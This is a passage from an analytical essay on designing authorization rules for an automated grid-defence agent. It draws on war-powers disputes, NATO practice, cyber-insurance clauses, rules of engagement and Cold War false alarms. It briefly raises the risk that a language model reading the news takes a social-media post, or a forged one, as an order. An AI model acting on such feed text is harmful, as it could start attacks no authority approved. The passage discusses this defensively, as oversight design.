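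Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) argues that the view of Congress, which passed the law, should outweigh the later view of the executive branch, which tried to veto it. It concedes that Congress would have a much stronger case if it had put its definition of hostilities in the statute. The executive's definition is easier to apply, since anyone present can see whether two units are exchanging fire. Navies often face each other in situations that could turn dangerous, and the committee's definition might start a 60-day clock in many of them.

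If state A had the same law, the committee's definition could already cover its nine-day standoff with B. The 1975 definition would cover neither the standoff nor a blackout, because no unit would have fired on another.

American courts have not settled the question. Anderson reports that they have dismissed suits over the 60-day limit without ruling on the merits, and that individual legislators usually lack standing to sue. He thinks a ruling is less unlikely than it used to be, because the Supreme Court held in 2012 that judges must decide whether a president's actions violate a statute. Until a court rules on the 60-day limit, the executive's reading largely prevails in practice.

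### Libya and the boat strikes

In 2011 the Obama administration reported its air operations in Libya to Congress, then argued at the 60-day mark that they were not hostilities. It relied on four factors in combination: US forces were playing a supporting role in a limited NATO mission, they faced little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate, and the United States was using limited military means. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, disagreed. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, chaired by a member of the president's party, approved legislation stating that the operations were hostilities. The four factors are relevant to how serious a war is, but each is a matter of degree, and an administration facing a deadline decided how much weight to give them.

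On 2 September 2025 the Trump administration began bombing boats that it said were smuggling drugs, first in the Caribbean and later also in the Pacific. It reported the first strike to Congress two days later, which set a deadline of 3 November under the War Powers Resolution. By 2 November it had carried out 15 strikes and killed 65 people. Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* relays an anonymous senior official's argument to the Washington Post that the law concerned placing American service members in harm's way. Drones launched from naval vessels had carried out most of the strikes, and those vessels were too far away for the boats' crews to endanger anyone on board.

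This argument has some basis in the 1975 definition, since an exchange of fire needs two sides. But presidents of both parties had reported one-sided strikes as hostilities, including cruise missile attacks on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998 and strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018. The administration had reported the first boat strike too, and its method had not changed by November. It also claimed that the United States was in a non-international armed conflict with the traffickers. Just Security objects that Congress chose "hostilities" in 1973 as the broader term, and would have found the idea of an armed conflict without hostilities nonsensical. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, adds that Congress has since used the word broadly. A 2019 resolution, which Trump vetoed, counted refuelling other countries' aircraft for the war in Yemen as hostilities.

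For automated systems, the boat strikes set the more important precedent. If hostilities require danger to a state's own troops, an uncrewed force can fight indefinitely without engaging in hostilities. A's defence agent is an extreme case because it could wipe one server after another in B without exposing any of A's soldiers to return fire, so a status based on this test would never change. A government that wants its declarations to restrain its automated systems therefore has to base them on what those systems do to others.

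### Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The Trump administration reported the operation, Epic Fury, to Congress on 2 March, which made 1 May the 60-day deadline under the War Powers Resolution. A ceasefire began on 7 April. The US Navy began blockading Iranian ports on 13 April, and on 19 April a destroyer fired on an Iranian-flagged ship to disable it, and Marines then seized it. On 1 May, Trump wrote to Congress that US forces and Iran had not exchanged fire since 7 April and that the hostilities "have terminated".

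The administration argued that the 60-day limit applies only while hostilities last, so any new fighting requires a new report and starts a new 60-day period. Anderson notes that administrations of both parties have used this "intermittent hostilities" argument, including Biden's for its strikes on Iran-backed militias in Iraq and Syria. He considers the 2026 version a stretch because earlier presidents generally used the argument only for actions they could plausibly present as separate, whereas Trump repeatedly threatened to resume the war. Even under the executive branch's own 1975 wording, hostilities were imminent if there was a serious risk from hostile fire, and it is hard to say that this risk had passed.

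Katherine Yon Ebright of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, said in Fortune's *Trump White House argues Iran war is over because of cease fire* (2026) that nothing in the text or design of the War Powers Resolution suggests that its clock can be paused or terminated. Senator Kelly's office argued in its *Letter to OLC* (2026) that the blockade itself constituted hostilities. The administration could reply that a destroyer firing on a ship that does not fire back is not an exchange of fire. That reply weakened on 5 May, when General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iran had attacked US forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. He placed all of these attacks below the threshold of restarting major combat operations, but the Resolution contains no such threshold.

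Within a few weeks, the US government held both that the hostilities were over and that the armed conflict continued. In April the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, defended the February attack under international law by arguing that it was part of an older armed conflict. Open Legal Blog Archive's *Laws of war* (2026) quotes him as saying that this conflict had been going on for years, or at least since June 2025, and had not ended in between. The department's statement added that the conflict "continues to this day".

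Lawyers can defend both the claim that hostilities have ended and the claim that the war continues, because an armed conflict may outlast a ceasefire and the War Powers Resolution uses its own terms. TWZ's *Iran Ceasefire Means Trump Needs No Congressional Approval To Continue War* (2026) quotes an official who said only that the hostilities had ended "for War Powers Resolution purposes". On the day of his letter, however, the president told an audience in Florida, "We're in a war".

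Any of these statements would have been a poor instruction for an automated defence system on a destroyer enforcing the blockade. Switching to peacetime settings because of the letter might have left the ship's crew exposed to the attacks that followed. If the system had relied on the State Department's memo, it might have treated Iranian boats as wartime targets and ended the ceasefire.

The official position changed again in July. US forces attacked Iran on 7 July after Iran struck merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026) reports that Trump's letter to Congress, dated 10 July, called the US strikes "defensive" and "limited" but left further action open. According to The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* (2026), the letter opened a new 60-day window. POGO's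 *The War Clock Never Stopped*, a commentary from an American watchdog group, objects that both sides kept launching strikes through May and the first half of June. It adds that the State Department had treated the much longer lull between June 2025 and February 2026 as part of one continuous conflict.

A window that opened in early July would have closed in early September. On 19 November the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a resolution directing Trump to end the war or get approval for it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*. Five days later, *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War* (Anderson, 2026) described the war as still being pursued.

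Army Times' *Pentagon moves recent KIA numbers from Iran war into overseas operations category* (2026) reports that the Pentagon began listing casualties from 7 July onward under "Overseas Operations" instead of Epic Fury, its operation in the Iran war. Hutch Post reports that a Pentagon official told reporters Epic Fury had concluded but would not give a date for its formal end. POGO warns that the change in listing could affect wounded troops' care and benefits.

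During the Tanker War of 1987–88, the Reagan administration reported its clashes with Iran to Congress as separate incidents, sometimes adding that it considered the matter closed. But the United States later argued before the International Court of Justice that judges should assess its use of force against the whole pattern of Iranian attacks. Presidents have also chosen words with the legal consequences in mind. Kennedy called his naval operation around Cuba in 1962 a "quarantine" because a blockade is an act of war.

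### NATO and the drones over Poland

Members of an alliance may also disagree about whether a conflict has begun. On the night of 9–10 September 2025, around twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace during an attack on Ukraine, and Polish and Dutch fighters shot some of them down. Poland said the incursion was deliberate. Russia said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland, and Trump suggested the incursion could have been a mistake. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, said the allies were still assessing whether it was intentional.

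Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which any member may do when it believes its territory, independence or security is threatened. Poland did not invoke Article 5, under which the allies treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. Two days after the consultations, NATO announced Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen air defences along its eastern flank, although it had not called the incursion an armed attack. Article 4 thus allowed the allies to become more alert before they agreed on what had happened. The pilots had already fired by then, under orders that did not depend on the outcome of the consultations.

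NATO's invocation of Article 5 would not be a simple signal for an automated system to switch to a "conflict" setting, because each ally decides for itself what action is necessary, and that action may not include force. NATO has invoked the article only once. On 12 September 2001 its council declared that the previous day's attacks on the United States would fall under Article 5 if they had been directed from abroad, and on 2 October it confirmed that they had been. Software that looked only for the words "Article 5" would have missed that the declaration was still conditional during those three weeks.

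### NotPetya and the insurers

Insurers have had to define conflict because many property policies exclude losses from war. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world and wiped their computers. In February 2018, the American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion, but its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government in peace or war.

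The insurers had a reasonable argument, because the exclusion also covered peacetime and an operation by one state's military to damage another country is hostile in the ordinary sense. Merck replied that it had bought cover against all risks and that no court had applied such an exclusion to anything like NotPetya. A New Jersey court agreed with Merck in 2021, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2023, holding that the exclusion required military action and did not apply to a cyberattack on a non-military company. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case. The food company Mondelez had settled a similar dispute with Zurich in 2022. The judges did not need to decide whether the governments were right to blame Russia, because even if they were, the malware would not have counted as warlike action under the policy.

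Lloyd's of London told its underwriters that from 31 March 2023 standalone cyber policies had to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. The policies also had to set out how the parties would attribute an attack to a state. Model clauses that a Lloyd's trade body published in 2021 had already proposed a method, and they explain more plainly than most military documents what to do when there is no official attribution. The main factor is whether the government of the country where the affected computers are located blames another state. Until it does, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference that a state was responsible. If the government takes unreasonably long or declines to say, the insurer must prove attribution with other evidence.

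Under these clauses, the grid company may lose its insurance payout if A's government publicly blames B for a serious blackout. The company would have a financial reason to prefer a vaguer statement, so it should not decide whether its agent treats B as an enemy.

### Designing a conflict status

The agent still needs an instruction from someone with authority. A conflict status can provide one if it is much narrower than a declaration of war or peace. A named authority sets the status to specify which rules currently apply. The status should state what the agent may do and leave open whether an armed conflict exists, which remains a question of fact. Legal duties to protect civilians should stay in force under every status, so that an official cannot switch them off by wrongly entering "peace".

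A would need separate entries for different actions. The periods below are only illustrative.

| Field | Isolating A's own substations | Active response against a foreign server |
|---|---|---|
| Who may set it | The energy minister or a named deputy on duty | The defence minister or a named deputy, with a second official's signature |
| Purpose | Isolating more substations than peacetime rules allow | Stopping commands from servers listed in the order |
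| Adversary | Any intruder | B, if A's intelligence service has attributed the operation to it |
| Region | A's control network | B's territory, excluding servers in third countries |
| Expiry | Seven days | 24 hours |
| Missing, expired or unverified | The agent may isolate a small preset number of substations | Forbidden |
| Two valid entries disagree | The narrower permission applies, and the agent alerts both offices | Forbidden until the offices resolve it |

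The purpose field deals with the problem raised by the Iran statements, that an official may tell Congress that hostilities have ended and tell a court that the conflict continues. Neither statement should change what the agent may do to a foreign server. Two entries conflict only if they give different answers for the same action, adversary, region and time. The adversary field matters less for isolation, since cutting off a substation protects it whether the attacker is B or a criminal gang. It is essential for an active response, because a server in a third country may belong to a hospital whose computers B has hijacked.

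An expiry date protects A if officials forget to withdraw a permission after a crisis, but it does little if they can renew the permission automatically. Presidents have done roughly this with the 60-day limit by reporting each round of fighting as a new event. Each renewal should therefore keep the date of the first order, and after a fixed number of renewals A's cabinet should have to approve the next one. The log should also preserve the status that applied when the agent acted, so that investigators can still see which permission the agent had if the government later reclassifies the crisis, as the Pentagon reclassified its casualties.

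The agent should accept a status only as a digitally signed record with a serial number and a time. The signature lets the agent check which office issued the record, and the serial number prevents an intruder from resending an old permission. The record should travel over a channel separate from the network the agent defends, since an intruder may already control that network. One authorized official should be enough to withdraw a permission, even if granting it requires two.

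Everything else that the agent reads about the crisis is at most evidence. On 10 July 2026 Trump announced on social media that the ceasefire with Iran was "OVER", and a language model that reads the news might easily take a post like that as an order. An attacker could also forge one. How the status enters the agent's rules depends on the software's design, but no text that arrives through an ordinary feed should be able to change it.

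With a restrictive fallback, B could try to keep A's agent on its peacetime rules by cutting the channel. A can reduce this risk for isolation by allowing enough containment in peacetime to keep most of the network running. For an active response, A probably has to accept the risk, because a permissive fallback would give the agent permission to attack B whenever a cable failed at night.

A's ministers may refuse to sign any status that names B, because the record could leak and B could treat it as preparation for war. Just Security notes that the US executive is similarly cautious and usually avoids stating outright that hostilities have begun, which made Trump's admission in the 1 May letter unusual. A's agent will therefore probably have no special status for most of the standoff, including the night when it finds the malware. A should test the fallback rules at least as carefully as the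 wartime ones.

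## Rules of engagement: hostile acts and hostile intent

Like A's agent, warship captains often have no official word on whether a conflict has begun. Governments issue rules of engagement, a military's own orders on when and how its forces may use force, rather than asking captains to work out whether one has. For self-defence, these rules depend mainly on what the other side is doing. If a missile is heading for the ship, the crew may shoot it down whether or not anyone has decided that there is a war.

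This makes rules of engagement an obvious model for an automated system. But the rules also let forces act before an attack if they believe one is coming, and that judgment is much harder to program.

### The American standing rules

The US military's standing rules date from 2005, and *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) still treated them as the baseline in March, although Defense Secretary Hegseth has derided "stupid rules of engagement". Much of the text is secret, and the copy that the Department of Defense (2023) released has many passages blacked out.

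A unit commander always has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property it has chosen to protect. It also includes force that directly obstructs the forces' mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. Commanders judge imminence from everything they know at the time, and under the rules imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". The term is therefore at least as flexible here as in the international law of self-defence.

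If time permits, the unit should warn the other side and let it withdraw. The unit's response may be stronger than the attack, but should not be larger or longer than a decisive defence requires.

Once a senior authority declares a force hostile, the basis for attack shifts "from conduct to status", according to the *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020), which the US Army publishes for its lawyers. US units may then attack members of that force without waiting for a hostile act, unless those members are surrendering or out of action through wounds or sickness. Few officials can make such a declaration. It resembles the adversary field in A's conflict status but covers much more. Declaring B's navy hostile would expose every ship in it to attack, while A's order would cover only the servers listed in it.

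Commanders adapt the standing rules to each mission. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement* compares the rules card a soldier carries to a Russian nesting doll, because it must stay within the orders of every commander above. Those orders combine law, national policy and local conditions. An engineer who programmed an agent from the card alone would leave out most of the reasoning behind it.

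Air-defence units also work under a simpler setting that a commander can change quickly. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

These settings assume that someone can tell friend from enemy, which makes them harder to copy into a defence agent than they look. "Free" is tolerable in airspace that airliners have left. But a grid company's network always carries some unfamiliar but legitimate traffic, such as a contractor logging in from a new address, and an agent set to "free" would attack it. "Hold" is safer, but it still permits self-defence, so the crew must judge hostile intent even under the strictest setting.

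### Narrower rules in Europe

American allies often set a different threshold for self-defence. *When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston 2017) compared how American, French, German and British forces understood self-defence in Afghanistan, using more than 75 interviews and research into each country's law. The three European states base a soldier's self-defence on domestic criminal law. They generally limit it to attacks that are under way or about to begin, and often treat force as a last resort.

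European soldiers may be able to shoot someone laying a mine, but their governments class this as offensive force, which needs specific authorization. Commanders and ministers can withhold that authorization, and in Afghanistan they often did. For an American unit, the same shot is self-defence, a right that no superior can take away from the unit's commander.

A French commander described a shepherd who was talking on his phone while a convoy left its base, clearly passing on the convoy's position. The commander regarded this as a hostile act but would not have ordered his men to shoot. He thought many other international forces would have fired.

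The narrower approach also leads to deaths. One British soldier told Gaston that it meant a much higher risk of "guys going home in bodybags". It can also stop troops from protecting civilians. A human rights investigator recalled gangs in the Central African Republic taunting French soldiers who they knew could not intervene.

Corn (2016) criticises the American rules in *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?*, which he wrote in a personal capacity while he was the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command. He argues that the rules stretch a model of national self-defence, designed for Cold War navies, to cover small units and individuals. An attack on a warship can reasonably count as an attack on the country, but bandits who raid a food depot guarded by a platoon are not attacking the United States. In Corn's view, soldiers use force as officials of the state and have no private right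 that overrides their orders.

Many soldiers would dispute this, but it is hard to dispute when applied to software. A defence agent has no claim to self-preservation that its owner must respect, so A can set much narrower rules for the agent than for its sailors.

### Misread intent in Afghanistan and Iraq

The fullest evidence on how often people misjudge hostile intent comes from ground wars. *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, concludes that mistaken judgments of hostile intent were a major reason US forces killed civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq. It draws on military documents, casualty data and about 50 interviews with serving personnel, veterans, embedded journalists and other experts.

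The clinic could not count those mistakes directly, so it looked at three kinds of operation that often depend on judgments of hostile intent: stopping vehicles at checkpoints and near convoys, searching homes, and air strikes. According to UN figures, these killed 2,050 civilians in Afghanistan from 2008 to 2013, about 70 percent of all civilian deaths caused by the Afghan government's forces and their international allies. This is at best an upper limit on the deaths caused by such mistakes, because many of the deaths must have had other causes. The Taliban and other insurgents killed more civilians overall.

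The interviews explain the errors better than the totals do. Soldiers at checkpoints fired on drivers who had faulty brakes, could not hear the warning shots, or were rushing a pregnant woman to hospital. One Army lawyer said that if a car kept speeding after a warning shot, soldiers inferred that the driver was knowingly breaking the rules. That inference is wrong if the driver did not notice the shot. During night raids, soldiers saw running away or shouting as threatening, although many people would do either if strangers broke down their door.

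The Harvard clinic blames the wording of the rules as well as the conditions. The sentence about imminence, added in 2005, sets no outer time limit. NATO defines "imminent" as "manifest, instant and overwhelming". The rules that US forces follow on American soil require both the capability to cause death or serious injury and a demonstrated intention to do so, and a handbook from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law uses a similar test. The clinic wants the US military to narrow its definition of "imminent", give soldiers more detailed guidance, train them on real mistakes and track casualties.

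Some evidence suggests that tighter orders reduce civilian deaths. In Afghanistan, air strikes killed 552 civilians in 2008 and 359 in 2009, the year the commander there restricted strikes on residential areas. The UN thought his order had contributed to the fall, but the figures are not adjusted for changes in the amount of fighting.

Gaston also found that American practice put civilians at greater risk, but her first round of interviews came from the clinic's 2012 project, so the two studies are not fully independent. She wants clear definitions of self-defence and hostile intent from all states, and outer limits on what counts as imminent. She also wants European governments to allow their soldiers more leeway than a civilian would have at home, and to make it harder for commanders to withdraw permission to respond to indirect threats.

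### USS *Stark* and USS *Vincennes*

During the Iran-Iraq War, two American warships in the Persian Gulf made opposite mistakes within fourteen months. The United States was protecting shipping there and was not formally at war with either country.

On the evening of 17 May 1987, the frigate *Stark* was patrolling in international waters. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, a radar aircraft warned the ship at 8 p.m. that an Iraqi Mirage fighter was approaching. The Navy's investigation (Department of the Navy, 2018, redacted) found that the crew tracked the fighter continuously once the ship's own radar picked it up. The Mirage turned several times, each time coming closer. It turned towards the ship when it was thirty miles away, and less than five minutes later two Exocet missiles hit the *Stark*, killing 37 sailors.

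The crew assumed the fighter would pass no closer than 11 nautical miles and prepared to collect data for a routine report. The officer in charge of the operations room gave little or no credence to the idea of an attack, although a Mirage could fire an Exocet from about 38 nautical miles. Nobody told the captain that the ship had the aircraft on radar. One weapons position was vacant, and the man assigned to another had left on personal business. The crew armed the decoy launchers seconds before the first missile struck and never fired a weapon.

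The Iraqi pilot also made a mistake. He believed his target was inside a zone where Iraq treated every ship as hostile, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported, but American tracking data put the *Stark* 10 to 15 nautical miles outside it.

The *Stark* mainly lacked readiness. Its crew could have called the captain, filled the empty positions and armed the decoys without any proof of hostile intent. The United States nevertheless revised its rules of engagement in response. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes the changes in his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The revised rules emphasised that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at and had an unambiguous duty to protect their crews.

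On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats after its helicopter came under Iranian fire. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield, and headed towards the ship. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide what to do after learning of the aircraft. He fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people aboard.

The ship's Aegis system, which combined radar, computers and weapons, had collected accurate data. The airliner was climbing inside a civilian air corridor. But an operator announced that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter after his equipment showed a military identification code that the airliner was not sending. He may have picked up another aircraft, because he had left the equipment's range setting on the airfield while the airliner flew away from it. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be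 a commercial flight, but nobody else in the operations room questioned the F-14 label.

Then another crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, and three others believed the same. The investigators could not explain this mistake. The first report of a descent reached Rogers 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire. The machine's altitude reading was correct, so the crew's error about altitude, at least, did not come from trusting the machine too much.

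Crowe had first told the public that the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside the corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation contradicted him on each point. Crowe still concluded that the crew's errors had probably not changed the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 label, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the crew would have treated it the same way. An attacker could send a civilian code or hide in an air corridor.

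Each of these arguments is reasonable, but together they left the airliner almost no way to show it was harmless except by answering the radio. Crowe faulted the airliner's crew for not monitoring the international distress frequency. He held Iran mainly responsible and found no culpable conduct on the ship, but he was not a neutral judge, because his own command had issued the mistaken account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Navy disciplined nobody but planned to change the displays.

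The *Stark*'s crew had presumed that an approaching aircraft was harmless, while the crew of the *Vincennes* presumed that one was hostile. Crowe cites the *Stark* as part of the background to Rogers's decision, and commanders briefed every arriving ship on past incidents and the current rules. Nobody can show that Rogers would have held fire without that history. He was in a gun battle, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July. These circumstances all favored firing, and so did the lesson the Navy drew from the *Stark*.

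### What a machine could have measured

Some of the evidence in these cases consisted of measurements, which a machine would have handled better than the crews did. To interpret the rest, someone had to guess why an aircraft was behaving as it was.

| Indication | What sensors can establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Course, speed and range | Whether the aircraft is approaching and when it could fire | An airliner may fly the same course as a fighter |
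| Altitude | Whether it is climbing or descending | An attacker can also fire while climbing |
| Identification code | Which code it is sending, if the receiver is following the right aircraft | An attacker can send a civilian code |
| Radar lock | Whether a targeting radar is pointing at the ship | Another aircraft may be supplying the target's position |
| Ignored warnings | That no answer came | Whether anyone heard or understood the warning |
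| Recent attacks | When and where they happened | Whether this aircraft has anything to do with them |

A simple rule about course and range cannot solve the problem, because one that made the *Stark* fire in time would also have made the *Vincennes* shoot down Flight 655, which flew straight towards it and was nine miles away when Rogers fired. Software would have corrected the report about altitude, but Crowe's argument suggests that a system built on the Navy's assumptions might have fired anyway.

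For operations at sea and in the air, the 2005 standing rules state that "no list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent." Before firing at an aircraft, commanders should consider whether it is civilian, in distress, lost, hijacked or carrying a defector. A designer can use this list of innocent explanations more easily than the definition of intent. The designer could require the system to check for these explanations before it acts, and to treat a failure to find one as weak evidence of hostile intent when it has had only seconds to look.

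### Hostile intent on a computer network

On A's network, a command that opens the breakers or locks engineers out of the controls would come closest to a hostile act. Evidence of hostile intent would have to come from preparations for that step, such as disabling the protection relays, erasing the backups that engineers need for recovery, or scheduling the same command at many substations for the same minute. These are much stronger signs of hostile intent than the presence of malware, because a spy has little reason to do any of them.

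The American rules for such cases are mostly secret. In the Department of Defense's copy, the legible lines on computer network defence cover identifying the source of a hostile act and affecting an adversary's or intermediary's systems "temporarily and minimally". The department blacked out the surrounding text, including any statement of who may approve these steps. Another legible line concerns actions that non-hostile forces are likely to perceive as American hostile intent. A's agent needs similar caution, because B's operators will be judging its behaviour too.

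Even with the secret passages, the naval model would fit a network badly. An aircraft takes minutes to come within range, and its approach is evidence of hostile intent. Malware that has sat in a substation for months is already within range, so its position doesn't indicate when B will use it. A ship can warn an aircraft, which can then turn away, but A's agent has no agreed channel to B's operators, and a warning would reveal what it had found. Destroying an incoming missile ends that threat, whereas disabling a foreign server may leave others able to send the same command.

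The standing rules' section on space operations is a closer match because it also covers remote equipment that is hard to observe. Under it, forces should favor "localized, reversible, temporary effects" and avoid actions that could escalate hostilities or interfere with another country's missile-warning systems. Whoever controls a satellite may always protect it passively, for example by moving it or switching it off, and isolating a substation is passive in the same sense.

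At 2:10 a.m., the new commands might count as hostile intent under the American definition, particularly after nine days of confrontation at sea. They would not meet the narrower test, which requires both capability and demonstrated intention, because the malware is evidence only of capability. A should have its agent apply the narrower test, even when deciding whether to isolate more than a few substations. The agent's finding of hostile intent should not replace the defence minister's order for an active response, no matter how high the agent's confidence.

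## What the evidence of an attack can and cannot show

A's agent can observe files, network traffic and the state of its own machines, but its rules depend on things it cannot observe, above all whether B's leaders have decided to attack. To infer these things from what it observes, the agent has to answer several questions, and evidence that answers one may not help answer the next. The times in the table are approximate.

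| Question | Evidence that bears on it | When it usually arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Is the event real? | A second sensor that works on a different principle; a check of the equipment that raised the alert | Seconds to minutes |
| Is it hostile? | What the intruder or aircraft does next; a search for tests, faults and accidents | Minutes to hours |
| Who did it? | Logs from the computers the intruder passed through; reused code and servers | Days to months |
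| Did a state order it? | Intercepted orders, payments, informants | Months or years, sometimes never |
| Is it spying or preparation for an attack? | The choice of target; functions built into the tools | Hours or days for the tools, but the purpose can change later |

At 2:10 a.m. the agent can check that the commands are real and start to examine what the malware can do. Almost all the information about B will arrive after the agent has acted or decided to wait.

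### False alarms in missile warning

The best-documented mistakes about whether an attack is real come from the Cold War and its aftermath.

| Date | Technical cause | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Test data simulating a Soviet attack reached live American displays | About 3 minutes of false data; 6 to 8 minutes until officers ruled out an attack | Satellites and radars were working and showed no missiles |
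| 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980 | A faulty computer component put random 2s into warning messages | 6 seconds, 33 minutes and 17 minutes | No sensor showed a launch, and command posts received different numbers |
| 26 September 1983 | Sunlight, probably reflected off high clouds, reached a Soviet satellite's infrared sensor | Under 5 minutes until the duty officer judged it false; 23 until he was sure | Only five missiles appeared |
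| 25 January 1995 | Russian radar operators did not recognise a Norwegian research rocket | Minutes, by most accounts | The rocket was flying away from Russia |

The apparent attack of 1979 looked convincing because it came from a scenario designed to test the system. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, saw more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on its display. Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, told President Carter that officers at other command posts had noticed anomalies within sixty seconds, because the sensors themselves were detecting nothing. Ten fighters still took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though he was not aboard.

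Newspapers blamed a technician who had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls that a distortion, because the data came from test software and reached the live display for reasons nobody could explain. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote after months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. NORAD then built a separate site for testing, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

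The false alert of June 1980 had a simpler cause. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to test the lines, in the same format as a real warning but with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing 46-cent chip turned some of the zeros into 2s. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) records that less than two minutes after the first false display on 3 June, Strategic Air Command ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD's own screens stayed clear because they received the data by another route.

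In their Senate report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) write that the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. Under the procedure, the conference that officers had called about the alarm was enough to launch it. NORAD later changed the format of the test message so that a single wrong digit could no longer make it look like an attack.

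One of these errors nearly reached the president. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, took a call in the night reporting 250 Soviet missiles, then a second call reporting 2,200. In a third call, a minute before he meant to wake Carter, he learned that other warning systems showed nothing. Robert Gates's memoir places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date fits better, because the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, while the 1979 one happened during the working day.

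American officers could dismiss these alarms quickly because they had two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor and radars detect the missile itself, so one fault or natural phenomenon is unlikely to cause a false alarm in both. On 6 June, displays at three command posts showed an attack, but their agreement was weak evidence because the same minicomputer fed all three. A dozen alerts from A's substations would be just as weak if they came from one detection program with a bad update. A voltage reading from an instrument that does not use the control network would give A's agent better evidence.

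If a second sensor detects nothing, that is much stronger evidence against a missile launch than against malware. A mass launch inevitably produces heat, so if working satellites detect none, there was almost certainly no launch. An intruder in a network tries to leave no trace, so A's agent should give little weight to a second program that finds nothing.

#### Petrov's five missiles

In 1983 the sensor was working as designed. Soviet satellites watched American missile fields at a grazing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from the ground. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) calculate in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the sun, the satellite and the missile fields lined up near the autumn equinox, and high clouds could then reflect sunlight toward the satellite. The Soviet Union later added a satellite that viewed the same fields from a different angle.

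The system reported five launches and rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alert was a malfunction. In BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that other observers had seen no missiles, though his instructions were to rely on the computer. He also distrusted the alert because it had passed 28 or 29 checks so cleanly. His best-known reason was that nobody would start a war with only five missiles. He still put the odds that the alert was real at 50-50. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, an automatic alert had already gone to the general staff.

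In 1983, Petrov expected a real American attack to involve many missiles, which the computer did not take into account. A designer could write that expectation into a program as a rule, but it would have been useless in 1979, when the false attack was as large as a real one would have been. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles in error if the sunlight that caused the 1983 alarm had produced hundreds of apparent launches. The rule could also lead the program to dismiss a real attack that began with one missile, a possibility Russian officers considered in 1995.

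### Real events with innocent explanations

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket carrying instruments to study the northern lights. It had four stages, and its flight resembled that of a Trident missile from an American submarine. A single warhead exploding high in the atmosphere could have blinded Russia's radars before a larger attack. The operators' tracking soon showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

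Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), but the radar crew did not know about it. The notice gave no exact time because the scientists were waiting for suitable conditions. The same problem would arise if one ministry ordered a security test on A's network and another ministry had not heard of it.

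Experts disagree about how dangerous the incident was. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) cites a former CIA official, who called it the most dangerous moment of the missile age, and Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, who rates the danger at three out of ten. President Yeltsin said that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged his use of the briefcase the next day. Podvig's account is more convincing because he says Russia's system was not designed to launch in response to a single missile, and Yeltsin had reason to remind the West of his arsenal while his army was struggling in Chechnya.

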